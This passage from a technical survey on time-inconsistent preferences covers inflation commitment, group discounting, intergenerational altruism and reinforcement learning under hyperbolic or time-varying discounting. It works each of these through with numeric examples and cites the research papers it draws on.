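Suppose also that the government's loss is half the squared distance of unemployment from 3, plus one eighth of squared inflation. If people expect inflation of e, the government minimises its loss by choosing inflation of 2 + e/2. Their expectation is correct only if e = 2 + e/2, which gives e = 4.

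| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government keeps a believed promise | 0% | 0% | 5% | 2 |
| Government breaks a believed promise | 0% | 2% | 4% | 1 |
| Nobody believes the promise | 4% | 4% | 5% | 4 |

Without a believable promise, inflation is 4% and unemployment is no lower than it would have been with stable prices.

Kydland and Prescott suggest binding the government with rules, such as a required delay before any change in policy takes effect. But in practice a rule has to be fairly simple, so it may prevent a good response to unforeseen events. As the Academy points out, a simple rule can therefore be worse than leaving the government free to choose.

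Several economists in the 1980s argued that reputation could replace a formal rule. Suppose people expect no inflation as long as the government has never broken its promise, and expect 4% forever once it has. Breaking the promise lowers the loss from 2 to 1 for one period, but raises it from 2 to 4 in every later period. If the government discounts by δ per period, it will keep the promise when

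1 ≤ 2δ/(1 − δ)

which means that δ must be at least 1/3. This works like the threat that supported higher saving across generations, and has the same limitations. Inflation of 4% in every period is also an equilibrium, and if there is a known last period, the promise is worthless in that period and therefore in all earlier ones.

Another solution is to let someone with different objectives make the later decision. In 1985, Kenneth Rogoff proposed an independent central bank run by someone who dislikes inflation more than most people do. If the central banker gives inflation twice as much weight as the government does, inflation falls from 4% to 2%, and the loss by the government's standard falls from 4 to 2.5. Giving inflation more weight still would reduce the loss further in this example, but a banker who cares about almost nothing else would do too little about unemployment in a crisis.

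New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom drew on this research when they reformed their central banks. The Academy reports that comparisons across countries and over time support the prediction that such reforms can lower inflation without raising average unemployment.

### Combining different discount rates

The government in these examples has a single objective, but an actual government has to combine the objectives of many people. If those people discount at different rates, the combined objective can be time-inconsistent even though each person's is consistent.

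Suppose a group has two members who discount by 0.9 and 0.5 per step, and at each date it averages their weights. The averages for the first few steps are as follows.

| Steps from now | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient member | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| Impatient member | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Average | 1 | 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.427 |

Offered a choice between 1 now and 1.3 at the next step, the group takes the 1, because it values the delayed 1.3 at only 1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91. If both rewards are two steps further away, the group values them at 0.53 and 0.555, so it plans to wait for the 1.3. Two steps later, it changes its mind and takes the 1. Neither member would change their mind alone, since the patient one prefers the 1.3 at both times and the impatient one prefers the 1.

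The impatient member cares so little about distant rewards that the patient member dominates the group's long-term plans. When the rewards are close, both members' preferences count. The group therefore appears to have a present bias that neither member has.

Jackson and Yariv (2011) prove in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that the problem extends beyond averaging. They consider people who all receive the same stream of consumption but discount it at different rates. If the method of combining their preferences never chooses an option when everyone prefers another, and no single person dictates the result, the group must be time-inconsistent for any difference in discount rates. In *Collective Time Preferences*, they add that this is true even if everyone gets the same satisfaction from consumption at each moment.

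For weighted averages, the result follows from Strotz's. A weighted average of 0.9ᵗ and 0.5ᵗ is geometric only if one member has all the weight, so a group that gives both members some weight and applies the average afresh at each date will be inconsistent.

Voting doesn't help, because the group can prefer one plan to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. For example, three voters with discount factors of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 might choose among three plans for consumption over three steps.

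| Plan | Consumption | Value at 0.5 | Value at 0.7 | Value at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15, 140, 0 | 85 | 113 | 141 |
| B | 0, 160, 0 | 80 | 112 | 144 |
| C | 62, 0, 101 | 87.25 | 111.49 | 143.81 |

A majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. Jackson and Yariv show that such inconsistencies are a general problem with voting on consumption streams.

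In a laboratory experiment, people made choices on behalf of others. About three quarters of these "social planners" were present-biased, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent. Some of what looks like a lack of self-control in collective decisions may therefore be an attempt to be fair to people with different discount rates.

The group can be consistent without a dictator if it calculates the average weights once, at the first date, and keeps using them. *Collective Intertemporal Choice* describes this solution as giving up time invariance, one of the three properties that Halevy separates. Two steps later, the group still gives the 1.3 a weight of 0.427 and the 1 a weight of 0.53, so it waits as planned. But the members' relative influence changes over time. After ten steps, the patient member's weight is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, while the impatient member's is about 0.001, so the impatient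 member, who had a say at the start, has almost none.

### Rewards that depend on history

The same difficulty arises when one agent, such as a household robot that serves two people, pursues several objectives. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of an agent that can work or play each day. Play gives a reward of 0.5, discounted by a factor of 0.5 per day, and work gives a reward of 0.3, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per day. The agent adds the two discounted sums.

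| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. The agent makes the same calculation every day, so it always plays and gets the worst result in the table.

Pitis proves that no way of combining the objectives can avoid this if it treats every date alike. His main assumptions are that each objective and the combined one rank uncertain outcomes by their expected value, that the combined objective is consistent over time, and that it is indifferent between two prospects whenever all the separate objectives are. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the combined value must then be a weighted sum, apart from a constant:

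V = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂

Suppose two ways of continuing from tomorrow are equally good for the second objective but differ by 1 for the first. Their combined values then differ by w₁ tomorrow. Today, the difference for the first objective is discounted to γ₁, so the combined values must differ by w₁γ₁. But if the combined objective is consistent and has a discount factor of γ, they must differ by γw₁, so γ must equal γ₁. The same argument with the objectives swapped shows that γ must equal γ₂, which is impossible if γ₁ and γ₂ differ.

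The solution is for the agent to multiply each objective's weight by that objective's own discount factor after each step. On the second day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Playing again before starting work is then worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, while starting work immediately is worth 2.70, so the agent keeps to its plan.

This makes the rewards non-Markovian, meaning they depend on more than the current state and action. The agent gets less for playing today because of what has already happened. To track this, it needs only one extra number for each objective. If the discount factors are constant, tracking the elapsed time would be enough.

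But Pitis doesn't think consistency is always desirable, because it lets the first decision-maker settle everything. If preferences change or new people take over, the plan still follows the original preferences. He proposes a compromise in which the agent gradually forgets old weights and returns to current ones. In one example, the agent's preferences shift over ten days towards playing once every ten days. An agent that forgets slowly plays once, works for 50 days, and then follows the new preference. Judged by the first day's preferences, this is worth 3.198, almost as much as the 3.2 from playing once and then working forever. An agent that uses only its current weights plays for the first five days, which is worth 2.635.

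### Games between inconsistent agents

If each of several agents is also time-inconsistent, its current self has to predict what the other agents and its own later selves will do. An equilibrium then requires that no agent can gain by changing its behaviour, given what the other agents do, and that no self can do so, given what its later selves do.

Suppose Ann and Ben share the leaking roof from the previous section and discount as its owner did. Whoever repairs it pays the 5, and both bear the cost of 2 for each day of delay. If they could both commit today, Ben might plan to repair the roof tomorrow while Ann never repairs it. Given Ann's plan, this is the best Ben can do, and Ann is happy to leave the repair to him. But tomorrow Ben will want to put it off for another day, so the plans are in equilibrium between the two people but not between Ben's present and future selves.

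If Ben instead repairs the roof on days 0, 3, 6 and so on, as long as it still leaks, and Ann never does, the equilibrium holds at both levels. Unless they randomise, the same person must be responsible for every repair. A self will wait at most two days for its own later repair, so the possible repair days can't be more than three days apart. But a self would wait almost five days for the other person to do it, so neither will repair the roof on a day when the other is due to repair it next.

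With many agents, such an equilibrium is very difficult to calculate. Mathematicians often simplify the problem by studying a mean-field game, in which there are so many agents that no single one affects the whole population. Each agent then responds only to the proportion of the population in each state. They hope the solution will also be nearly right for a large but finite number of agents.

Bayraktar and Wang (2023), in *On Time-Inconsistency in Mean Field Games*, find that a mean-field equilibrium may not be an approximate equilibrium for a finite number of agents when those agents are time-inconsistent. In the usual kind of mean-field equilibrium, no self of any agent wants to deviate as long as the population develops as predicted. When a finite number of agents use the same strategies, the result is approximately optimal only for agents that can commit at the start. The usual guarantee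 assumes that the agents' starting states are a random sample from the predicted population. By the time a later self chooses, the actual population may differ from the prediction, and that self may then want to deviate.

Bayraktar and Wang therefore define a stricter "consistent equilibrium". They prove that it remains approximately an equilibrium for sophisticated agents in large finite games. They also show that the consistent equilibria of finite games can approach a consistent equilibrium of the mean-field game as the number of agents grows.

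*Variance strikes back* (Possamaï and Rossato, 2025) studies players in continuous time whose objectives depend non-linearly on the mean of the outcome, as a variance penalty does. Each player would be time-inconsistent even alone, for the reason He and Zhou's coin toss illustrated. Possamaï and Rossato describe the equilibria of an N-player game by a system of 3N linked equations. Three equations are enough for the mean-field game, which approximates a symmetric game with very many players. Possamaï and Rossato also calculate how quickly the N-player solutions approach the mean-field solution as N grows. Their proof assumes that the mean-field game has only one equilibrium. This is a substantial assumption, because even a single agent can have several equilibria, as the example of the homeowner with a leaking roof shows.

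## Objectives that count the well-being of later agents

In the problems so far, anyone who knew the whole worldline could calculate the value of every objective. The difficulty was finding out which worldline an action would lead to. But an objective can itself contain a regress. Suppose each generation cares about both its own consumption and the next generation's utility. Then even if we know what every generation will consume, we need the second generation's utility to calculate the first's, the third's to calculate the second's, and so on.

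*A Theory of Intergenerational Altruism* (Galperti and Strulovici 2017) calls this kind of concern pure altruism. A purely altruistic generation cares about its descendants' total utility, or well-being, including the part that comes from their own altruism.

### When the chain has a value

Let u(t) be the satisfaction that generation t gets from its own consumption, and U(t) its well-being. In the simplest case, each generation gives the next one's well-being a weight of a:

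U(t) = u(t) + aU(t+1)

If we replace U(t+1) with its own definition, then do the same for U(t+2) and so on, we get

U(t) = u(t) + a u(t+1) + a² u(t+2) + … + aⁿ U(t+n)

If a is below 1 and well-being stays within fixed bounds, the last term approaches zero as n grows, leaving geometric discounting with γ = a. U(t) therefore has a definite value even though the chain never ends.

The bounds are necessary. Suppose a is 1/2 and nobody ever consumes anything, so u is always 0. A well-being of 0 for everyone satisfies the equation, but so does 1 for the first generation, 2 for the next, then 4, 8 and so on. Each generation is then happy only because its children are twice as happy. If a is 1 and u is always 1, well-being has to fall by 1 every generation, forever, so there is no bounded solution.

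### Caring about every later generation

A grandmother may care about her granddaughter directly, and not only because her son does. Suppose each generation gives the well-being of the generation k steps later a weight of bdᵏ:

U(t) = u(t) + b[dU(t+1) + d²U(t+2) + d³U(t+3) + …]

Call the sum in brackets S(t), so that U(t) = u(t) + bS(t). The first term of S(t) is dU(t+1), and the other terms add up to dS(t+1). Therefore

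S(t) = dU(t+1) + dS(t+1) = d u(t+1) + d(1 + b)S(t+1)

This equation links S(t) only to S(t+1), so we can solve it by substitution as before. Let δ = d(1 + b). If δ is below 1,

S(t) = d[u(t+1) + δu(t+2) + δ²u(t+3) + …]

Putting this into U(t) = u(t) + bS(t), and writing β for b/(1 + b), gives

U(t) = u(t) + β[δu(t+1) + δ²u(t+2) + δ³u(t+3) + …]

This is quasi-hyperbolic discounting. With b = 1 and d = 0.45, β is 0.5 and δ is 0.9. We can check this by counting the routes by which a later generation's consumption matters to the present one. A great-grandchild's consumption matters directly, through the child, through the grandchild, and through both in turn. Each route contributes 0.45³.

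| Generations later | Weight on its well-being | Number of routes | Weight on its consumption | 0.5 × 0.9ᵏ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.450 | 1 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.203 | 2 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| 3 | 0.091 | 4 | 0.365 | 0.365 |
| 4 | 0.041 | 8 | 0.328 | 0.328 |

The credit for this link between altruism and discounting belongs to Saez-Marti and Weibull (2005), in *Discounting and altruism to future decision-makers*, although Zeckhauser and Fels had studied a similar model in 1968. An earlier version, *Discounting and Future Selves* (2002), gives a formula that works for any list of discount weights. If f(k) is the weight on consumption k steps later, the weight on well-being at that distance is

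w(k) = f(k) − [f(k−1)w(1) + f(k−2)w(2) + … + f(1)w(k−1)]

The bracket contains the concern that already arrives through the generations in between, and w(k) is whatever direct concern is left over.

In the grain example, each generation gave half weight to anything a later generation ate. By the formula, this is equivalent to giving a weight of 1/2 to the next generation's well-being and 1/4 to that of the generation after. Saez-Marti and Weibull point out that 1/2 is also the genetic relatedness of parents and children. Under geometric discounting, w(1) is γ and all other weights are zero.

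Some discount weights imply spite, meaning a negative weight on a later self's well-being. An agent with a two-step horizon, like the one that postponed its reward forever, gives the next step full weight and later steps none. But its next self will care about the step after that, so the agent has to cancel this concern by putting a weight of −1 on the well-being of its self two steps ahead. Saez-Marti and Weibull prove that no weight on a later self's well-being is negative if the ratio of each discount weight to the one before it never falls. Geometric, quasi-hyperbolic and ordinary hyperbolic discounting all meet this condition.

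Weights on well-being can fall much faster than weights on consumption. *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency* (Galperti and Strulovici, 2013) applies the conversion to estimates of β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95 for consumers. With these values, the weight on consumption falls by 5% a year after the first year. The implied d is 0.285, so the weight on well-being falls by more than 70% a year.

### Why the generations still disagree

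Solving the chain gives each generation a ranking of complete histories, but not a prediction of what its successors will do. In the grain example, if generation 2 plants instead of eating, its well-being falls from 6 to 4.5, and generation 3's rises from 0 to 9. Generation 1 counts the loss at half weight, as 0.75, and the gain at quarter weight, as 2.25, so it wants generation 2 to plant. Generation 2 prefers to eat, because the 4.5 already includes its concern for generation 3 and is still less than 6.

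The generations in Phelps and Pollak's saving problem disagree for the same reason. The quasi-hyperbolic weights amount to direct concern for all later generations, so each generation wants its successors to save more than they will.

Galperti and Strulovici prove that this conflict is unavoidable if purely altruistic generations have identical preferences and care directly about descendants beyond their children. Strotz's theorem implies the same for discounted sums of descendants' well-being, but Galperti and Strulovici's result also covers other ways of combining it.

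In their earlier paper, Galperti and Strulovici argue that geometric discounting is therefore a strange ideal. Suppose you win a trip to Hawaii that is two weeks away. Next week you will be looking forward to it. If you discount geometrically, today you either overlook that pleasure and count only the trip itself, or care about the trip only because next week's self will be looking forward to it. They find the first attitude illogical and the second unsatisfactory, and conclude that we should expect people to be inconsistent.

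This argument assumes that U measures well-being that a later self will really have. Economists often use U only to summarise how someone ranks consumption plans, and in that case a geometric discounter overlooks nothing, because there is no further quantity to count. Choices between consumption plans can't show which interpretation is right, since a person who cares directly about all later selves' well-being, with weights bdᵏ, makes the same choices as one who cares only about consumption and discounts it quasi-hyperbolically.

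### Axioms for direct altruism

Galperti and Strulovici start from one generation's ranking of consumption histories, without assuming a formula for well-being, and ask which properties would make that ranking equivalent to direct, pure altruism. Some of their axioms are technical and require, for instance, that the ranking be complete, transitive and continuous. The others are about altruism, and we can state them using a grandmother as an example.

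- If her own consumption is the same in two histories and she thinks every descendant would be indifferent between them, she is indifferent too.
- The way she trades off some descendants' well-being against each other doesn't depend on how well off the rest are, or on her own consumption.
- Other things being equal, she is better off if her son is. Effects in the infinitely distant future can't reverse a preference that holds for every finite number of generations.
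- Suppose her own consumption is the same in two histories, her son would be indifferent between them, and she prefers one because of his descendants. If he dropped out of the family line and everyone after him moved up a place, she would still prefer it.

The last of these, which they call altruism stationarity, separates direct altruism from the geometric case. In the geometric case, her son's indifference would make her indifferent as well. Together, the axioms hold exactly when her well-being can take the form

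U(t) = u(t) + dG(U(t+1)) + d²G(U(t+2)) + d³G(U(t+3)) + …

where d is between 0 and 1, and G is a bounded, increasing function that converts a descendant's well-being into satisfaction for her. G can't rise too steeply: an extra unit of a descendant's well-being must add less than (1 − d)/d to it. Since d + d² + d³ + … equals d/(1 − d), making all her descendants better off by 1 then adds less than 1 to her own well-being, which keeps the chain from blowing up.

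If G is curved, the weight she gives to one descendant's consumption depends on what the others consume. For example, suppose G flattens as well-being rises. If a distant descendant becomes poorer, earlier descendants are worse off too, so their extra consumption matters more to her. Galperti and Strulovici add a final axiom that rules out this dependence, so G must be a straight line, G(U) = bU, and quasi-hyperbolic discounting follows.

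Phelps and Pollak introduced those weights to describe "imperfect" altruism and treated geometric discounting as perfect altruism. Galperti and Strulovici reverse the labels, because a geometric discounter cares about her grandchildren's well-being only insofar as it affects her children's.

One weakness is that the grandmother judges her descendants' well-being by her own preferences. Millner (2016) finds that derivations of geometric or quasi-hyperbolic discounting from pure altruism generally fail when generations have different preferences. Galperti and Strulovici defend the assumption by arguing that she may have no better guess about the preferences of people born long after her death. That is a reasonable account of her choices, but if her guess is wrong, she may also mispredict what her descendants will do.

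### Inefficient plans

David Pearce studied the resulting choice problem in 1983. In his model, as Galperti and Strulovici describe it, finitely many generations share a cake, and each cares about the well-being of either all later generations or all other generations. He proved that every equilibrium is inefficient.

Suppose three generations share 100 units of cake, satisfaction is the logarithm of consumption, b is 1 and d is 0.45. Generation 2 gives its own satisfaction a weight of 1 and generation 3's a weight of 0.45, so it eats 1/1.45, or about 69%, of whatever it inherits. Generation 1 gives the satisfaction of generations 1, 2 and 3 weights of 1, 0.45 and 0.405, so it eats 100/1.855, or 53.9 units. The table compares this equilibrium with another division of the cake.

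| | Equilibrium | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Amounts eaten | 53.9, 31.8, 14.3 | 50, 32, 18 |
| Well-being of generation 1 | 6.621 | 6.642 |
| Well-being of generation 2 | 4.656 | 4.766 |
| Well-being of generation 3 | 2.661 | 2.890 |

All three generations prefer the alternative. But if generation 1 left 50 units, generation 2 would eat 34.5 of them instead of 32, and generation 1's well-being would be 6.616, slightly lower than in equilibrium.

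According to Galperti and Strulovici, Pearce left it open whether such equilibria are inefficient because the generations can't coordinate or because their goals are inconsistent. They say their own result shows that inconsistent goals are the cause. In the cake example, though, both explanations seem right, because generations 1 and 2 disagree about how to divide what generation 1 leaves, but a binding agreement would make everyone better off.

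A planner who adds up the well-being of all generations may avoid the inconsistency. If generations use the weights bdᵏ, and the planner gives generation t's well-being a weight of dᵗ, then Galperti and Strulovici show that the total is

u(0) + δu(1) + δ²u(2) + …

With d = 0.45, the planner discounts satisfaction by a factor of 0.9 per generation and is time-consistent, although none of the generations is. This gives some support to the common practice of judging present-biased people's choices by dropping β. But the method fails when the generations are themselves time-consistent. If they discount geometrically by a factor of 0.9 and the planner weights their well-being by 0.9ᵗ, the planner's weights on satisfaction are 1, 1.8, 2.43 and so on. These are not geometric, so the planner is time-inconsistent.

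### When concern runs both ways

Children also care about their parents, and people care about others of their own age. The chain can then return to where it started. One of the puzzles in *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue*, by the economist Theodore Bergstrom, concerns Romeo and Juliet, who love spaghetti and each other. Suppose Romeo gives Juliet's well-being a weight of r and she gives his a weight of j:

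U_R = u_R + rU_J

U_J = u_J + jU_R

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

U_R = (u_R + r u_J)/(1 − rj)

If r and j are both 1/2 and each gets 3 from a plate of spaghetti, each has a well-being of 6. If both weights are 1, there is no solution, because each would have to be happier than the other by 3. If both weights are 2, the solution is −3 for each. Romeo and Juliet are then each miserable because the other is, and larger plates would make both more miserable. Calculating their well-being in rounds with these weights, starting from the spaghetti alone, gives 3, 9, 21 and so on without limit.

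*Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (Bergstrom 1999) shows that the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices covers the well-behaved systems of this kind. When people are benevolent and each person's well-being is a weighted sum, the condition is that we can choose a unit of well-being for each person so that everyone's weights on the others add up to less than 1. For two people, this is possible exactly when rj is below 1. So r can be greater than 1, which means Romeo can care about Juliet more than about his own dinner. For example, if r = 2 and j = 0.4, measuring Romeo's well-being in units 2.2 times as large changes the weights to about 0.91 and 0.88.

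Bergstrom extends the theory to infinitely many generations. In the one-way chains above, every generation has the same weights. These weights add up to less than 1 exactly when a is below 1 in the simple chain, or δ is below 1 in the quasi-hyperbolic chain.

Adding people can make a working system fail. Suppose parents and children weight each other's well-being at 0.6, and grandparents and grandchildren at 0.36. The system works with two generations. With three, the middle generation's weights add up to 1.2, and in the solution everyone's consumption again makes the oldest generation worse off. Galperti and Strulovici show that, for a three-generation system to work, the product of the forward and backward weights between neighbours has to be below 1/3, and here it is 0.36.

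Even when a solution exists, it may be surprising, because descendants' concern for the oldest generation can make that generation more willing to give up consumption for them. Suppose there are three generations, with weights of 0.5 between adjacent generations and 0.25 between grandparents and grandchildren. If each generation cares only about its descendants, the oldest weights the three generations' satisfaction at 1, 0.5 and 0.5. If the younger generations also care about their elders, with the same weights, those figures become 1, 0.83 and 0.67. This happens because the two younger generations now raise each other's well-being, and the oldest generation cares about both.

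Gonzalez, Lazkano and Smulders (2017), in *Future-biased intergenerational altruism*, find that when overlapping generations care about the well-being of their immediate ancestors and descendants, people become more impatient about delays that are further off. This is the opposite of quasi-hyperbolic discounting. A government that represents the people now alive may then want later governments to be less patient than they will be. Gonzalez and colleagues show that this conflict can give governments a reason to set up and maintain pay-as-you-go pensions, in which today's workers pay for today's retirees.

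## Learning algorithms whose objectives change with time

A reinforcement learning agent has to estimate from experience what its actions will lead to, whereas the generations sharing a cake and the owner of the leaking roof already know. The standard learning methods rely on geometric discounting. Value iteration revises a table of values until it stops changing. Policy iteration calculates the values of a policy, switches to the action that looks best in each state, and repeats. The guarantees for both methods no longer hold when the objective is time-inconsistent.

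### Why the standard methods fail

With geometric discounting, today's value is today's reward plus γ times tomorrow's value. Suppose instead that a reward t days away is weighted by 1/(1 + t). One continuation gives a reward of 6 tomorrow, and another gives 12 the day after. Tomorrow's self values both at 6, but today's self values them at 3 and 4. So today's value can't be computed from today's reward and tomorrow's value alone, and an algorithm has to keep track of what later rewards are worth to each earlier self.

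With geometric discounting, every round of policy iteration is an improvement, because switching to a better action in one state never lowers the value of another. This can fail with other kinds of discounting, as shown by an example from Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. A person can go home or buy a gym membership, which costs 1. At the next step, a member can go home or exercise. Exercising gives a reward of −16, followed by a reward of 30 one step later. The discount weights are again 1/(1 + t).

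| Plan | Value before buying | Value once a member |
|---|---|---|
| Buy, then exercise | −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 | −16 + 15 = −1 |
| Buy, then go home | −1 | 0 |
| Go home without buying | 0 | – |

Suppose policy iteration starts with "buy, then exercise". In the first round, it changes the member's action to going home, which raises the value to the member from −1 to 0 but lowers the value to the buyer from 1 to −1. In the second round, it changes the buyer's action to going home too. The final policy is worth 0 to the buyer, although the initial policy was worth 1.

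The final policy is the one a sophisticated person would follow. When policy iteration stops, no self can gain by changing its own action, so the result is an equilibrium. But the iteration may never stop if there is no last date, as happened when the owner of the leaking roof learned from her own behaviour.

### Combining many discount factors

Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, found a way to go on using standard methods. They write the hyperbolic weight as an average of geometric weights:

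1/(1 + kt) = ∫₀¹ γ^(kt) dγ

For instance, if k = 1, a reward two steps away has a weight of 1/3, the average of γ² over all γ from 0 to 1. For any fixed policy, an action's hyperbolic value is therefore the average of its geometrically discounted values. In practice, the agent learns values for a limited number of discount factors, using one neural network with a separate output for each. It then combines these values in a weighted sum.

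Fedus and colleagues justify hyperbolic discounting by uncertainty about risk. A known, constant chance of dying at each step leads to geometric discounting. If the agent is unsure of the risk and its beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution, its chance of surviving t steps is 1/(1 + kt), which is the hyperbolic discount function.

They test this in an environment where the agent chooses one of several paths. Path i is i² steps long and gives a reward of i at the end. Each episode has a different, hidden risk of dying. With k = 0.05, the fourth path is worth 4/1.8, or about 2.22, and a tenth path would be worth 1.67. An agent with a single discount factor of 0.975 also picks the fourth path, but would value the tenth at only 0.80. The combined values had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for the single discount factors tested.

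This agent makes only one decision, so it has no chance to change its plan. In longer problems, uncertainty about risk doesn't justify time inconsistency. With k = 1, an agent has a 1/2 chance of surviving one step and a 1/3 chance of surviving two. Once it has survived the first step, its chance of surviving the next rises to 2/3, because survival is evidence that the risk is low. An agent that starts again from 1/2 ignores that evidence. If it used the evidence, its weights on the remaining steps would keep their original proportions and it would be consistent.

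When the agent makes several decisions, its behaviour depends on which later actions each set of values is based on. If every set is based on the policy the agent will really follow, an agent that always takes the action with the highest average value is sophisticated. In the gym example, every set is then based on a member going home, so buying is worth −1 and the agent doesn't buy.

Ordinary Q-learning, run separately for each discount factor, instead computes each set of values as if later actions will be the best ones for that discount factor. The values for γ above 8/15 are based on a member exercising, and those for lower γ on a member going home. The average value of buying is then 1.76, even though the best plan is worth only 1. The agent buys the membership but then goes home, because exercising has an average value of −1.

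A naive agent would do the same here, but averaging can also lead to mistakes that a naive agent would avoid. If the membership cost 2.5, the best plan that includes buying it would be worth −0.5, so a naive agent wouldn't buy it. An agent that averages would, because the average would still be 0.26. No single plan achieves this average, because it combines the results of incompatible plans.

For a precommitted agent, all the values must assume the same plan, and the weight on each must be multiplied by its own discount factor after every step, as in Pitis's method. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (Cao and Wang, 2026) describes earlier learning algorithms for hyperbolic discounting as designed mainly to find precommitted policies.

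Fedus and colleagues also tried their method on Atari video games. Adding it to Rainbow, a strong existing agent, improved scores in 14 of 19 games. But another version, which learned the same set of values and then acted on a single discount factor, did about as well. The improvement therefore seems to come from learning about several time horizons at once, which may help the network represent the game, and not from choosing actions by hyperbolic discounting.

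### Learning an equilibrium

Other algorithms look for an equilibrium among the agent's selves at different times. For problems with a last step, *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (Lesmana and Pun, 2021) proposes backward policy iteration, which updates the policy from the last step to the first, as in backward induction.

If the values are exact, one backward pass gives a subgame-perfect equilibrium. A learning agent has only estimates, so it needs repeated passes. Working backwards still helps, because no self responds to an out-of-date prediction. In the gym example, ordinary policy iteration needed two rounds because the buyer first responded to a member who would exercise. A backward pass changes the member's action first, so the buyer's action is correct after one pass.

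Lesmana and Pun derived two training algorithms from this method and tested them on an investment problem with a penalty on variance. Chen, Li and Saunders (2025), in *Exploratory Mean-Variance with Jumps*, study the same kind of problem in markets where prices can jump. They derive an equilibrium policy in which the agent explores by drawing its investment from a normal distribution centred on the equilibrium amount.

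Without a last step, a backward pass has no starting point. In *Reinventing Policy Iteration Under Time Inconsistency*, Lesmana, Su and Pun (2022) examine whether standard policy iteration leads to a subgame-perfect equilibrium in this setting, and find both merits and shortcomings. They then propose backward Q-learning to search for an equilibrium under non-geometric discounting, and compare it with other versions of policy iteration in two small grid environments.

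Cao and Wang give conditions under which policy iteration finds an equilibrium over an infinite horizon. They add λ times the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, to the reward. The best response then gives every action some probability and better actions more, so behaviour no longer jumps when values change slightly. They prove that an equilibrium exists even with infinitely many states and some kinds of unbounded rewards. As λ shrinks to zero, some sequence of these equilibria approaches an equilibrium of the original problem, in which the selves may still randomise.

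If discounting is strong enough, policy iteration converges to the only equilibrium of the problem with the bonus. After n rounds, apart from a factor that depends on the state, the most a self can gain by deviating in the original problem is at most

C × [λ(1 + |ln λ|) + θⁿ⁻¹ × initial error]

C is a constant, and θ must be below 1. The first term is the error caused by the bonus, and a smaller λ reduces it. But θ is proportional to 1/λ, so a smaller λ also slows convergence and eventually removes the guarantee.

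Cao and Wang also show how policy iteration can fail when discounting is weak. In their example, an agent pays 2 per step until it leaves a state. At each step it chooses its probability a of leaving and pays an extra 4a, so leaving for certain costs an extra 4. The weight on a cost t steps away is ½ × 0.99ᵗ + ½ × 0.01ᵗ. Costs after today therefore count about half, and the problem closely resembles the leaking roof.

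If later selves would leave immediately, today's self estimates their costs at about 3, which is less than the cost of 4 for leaving now, so it stays. If later selves would almost never leave, it estimates their costs at about 51, so it leaves. Policy iteration alternates between these two policies forever and never reaches an equilibrium between them, in which each self leaves with a probability of about 0.48.

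Results for continuous time are also recent. *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency* (2026) shows that policy iteration with an entropy bonus converges exponentially when there is a fixed end date, even though an individual round may not improve the policy. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) describes progress on learning equilibria in continuous time as very limited and points to conceptual and technical difficulties with randomised policies.

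### How hard it is to compute an equilibrium

*Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that always discounts geometrically but may use a different factor at each step. At step t, the agent applies the factor g(t) to all future rewards, so a fall in the factor can make it change its plans.

In one of their examples, an agent starts at home. It can stay there for a reward of 4, or go out for a reward of 0 and return at the next step for a reward of 10. It can also move away permanently for a reward of 4, then earn 3 at every later step. The agent's first self has a discount factor of 0.1, and all later selves have a factor of 0.8.

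The first self would most like to stay at home forever, which is worth 4.44 to it. But if it stays today, the later selves will alternate between going out and returning, which is worth only 4.10 to the first self. Moving away is worth 4.33, so it moves. The next self then gets 15 by its own weights instead of the 22.2 it could have had by alternating.

Lattimore and Hutter had already proved that an equilibrium exists in such problems, but their proof doesn't give a way to calculate it. Gan and colleagues give a method for problems with finitely many states and actions, provided that g(t) approaches a limit as t grows and that the limit is not a degenerate point. A degenerate point is a discount factor at which policies tie for best even though their values differ at other discount factors. In the example, 2/3 is a degenerate point because staying at home and alternating are both worth 12.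 If the discount factors approached 2/3 from both sides, the selves could keep switching between the two policies forever.

Each problem has only finitely many degenerate points. If the limit isn't one of them, all selves after some step T have the same optimal policy. Backward induction can start from that policy, even though the problem has no last step.

The calculation may still take a very long time. Gan and colleagues prove that deciding whether some equilibrium starts with a given action is EXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time in every case. This is true even if the discount factor is constant up to step T and zero afterwards.

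The problem is hard because a short description can specify an enormous number of steps, not because the selves conflict. Each extra binary digit in T doubles its possible size. The proof starts from an ordinary planning problem with a constant discount factor and a last step, which is already EXPTIME-complete. The hardness disappears if the size of the problem grows in proportion to T itself.

An approximate equilibrium, in which no self can gain more than ε by deviating, exists even if the limit of g(t) is a degenerate point. Gan and colleagues find one by choosing a step after which g(t) barely changes, treating g(t) as constant from then on, and working backwards. Ignoring everything after some distant step isn't enough, because infinitely many selves still have to choose, and each one's result depends on the choices of the next few. If the limit is safely below 1, the running time depends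 mainly on how quickly g(t) settles.

### Inferring what an inconsistent agent wants

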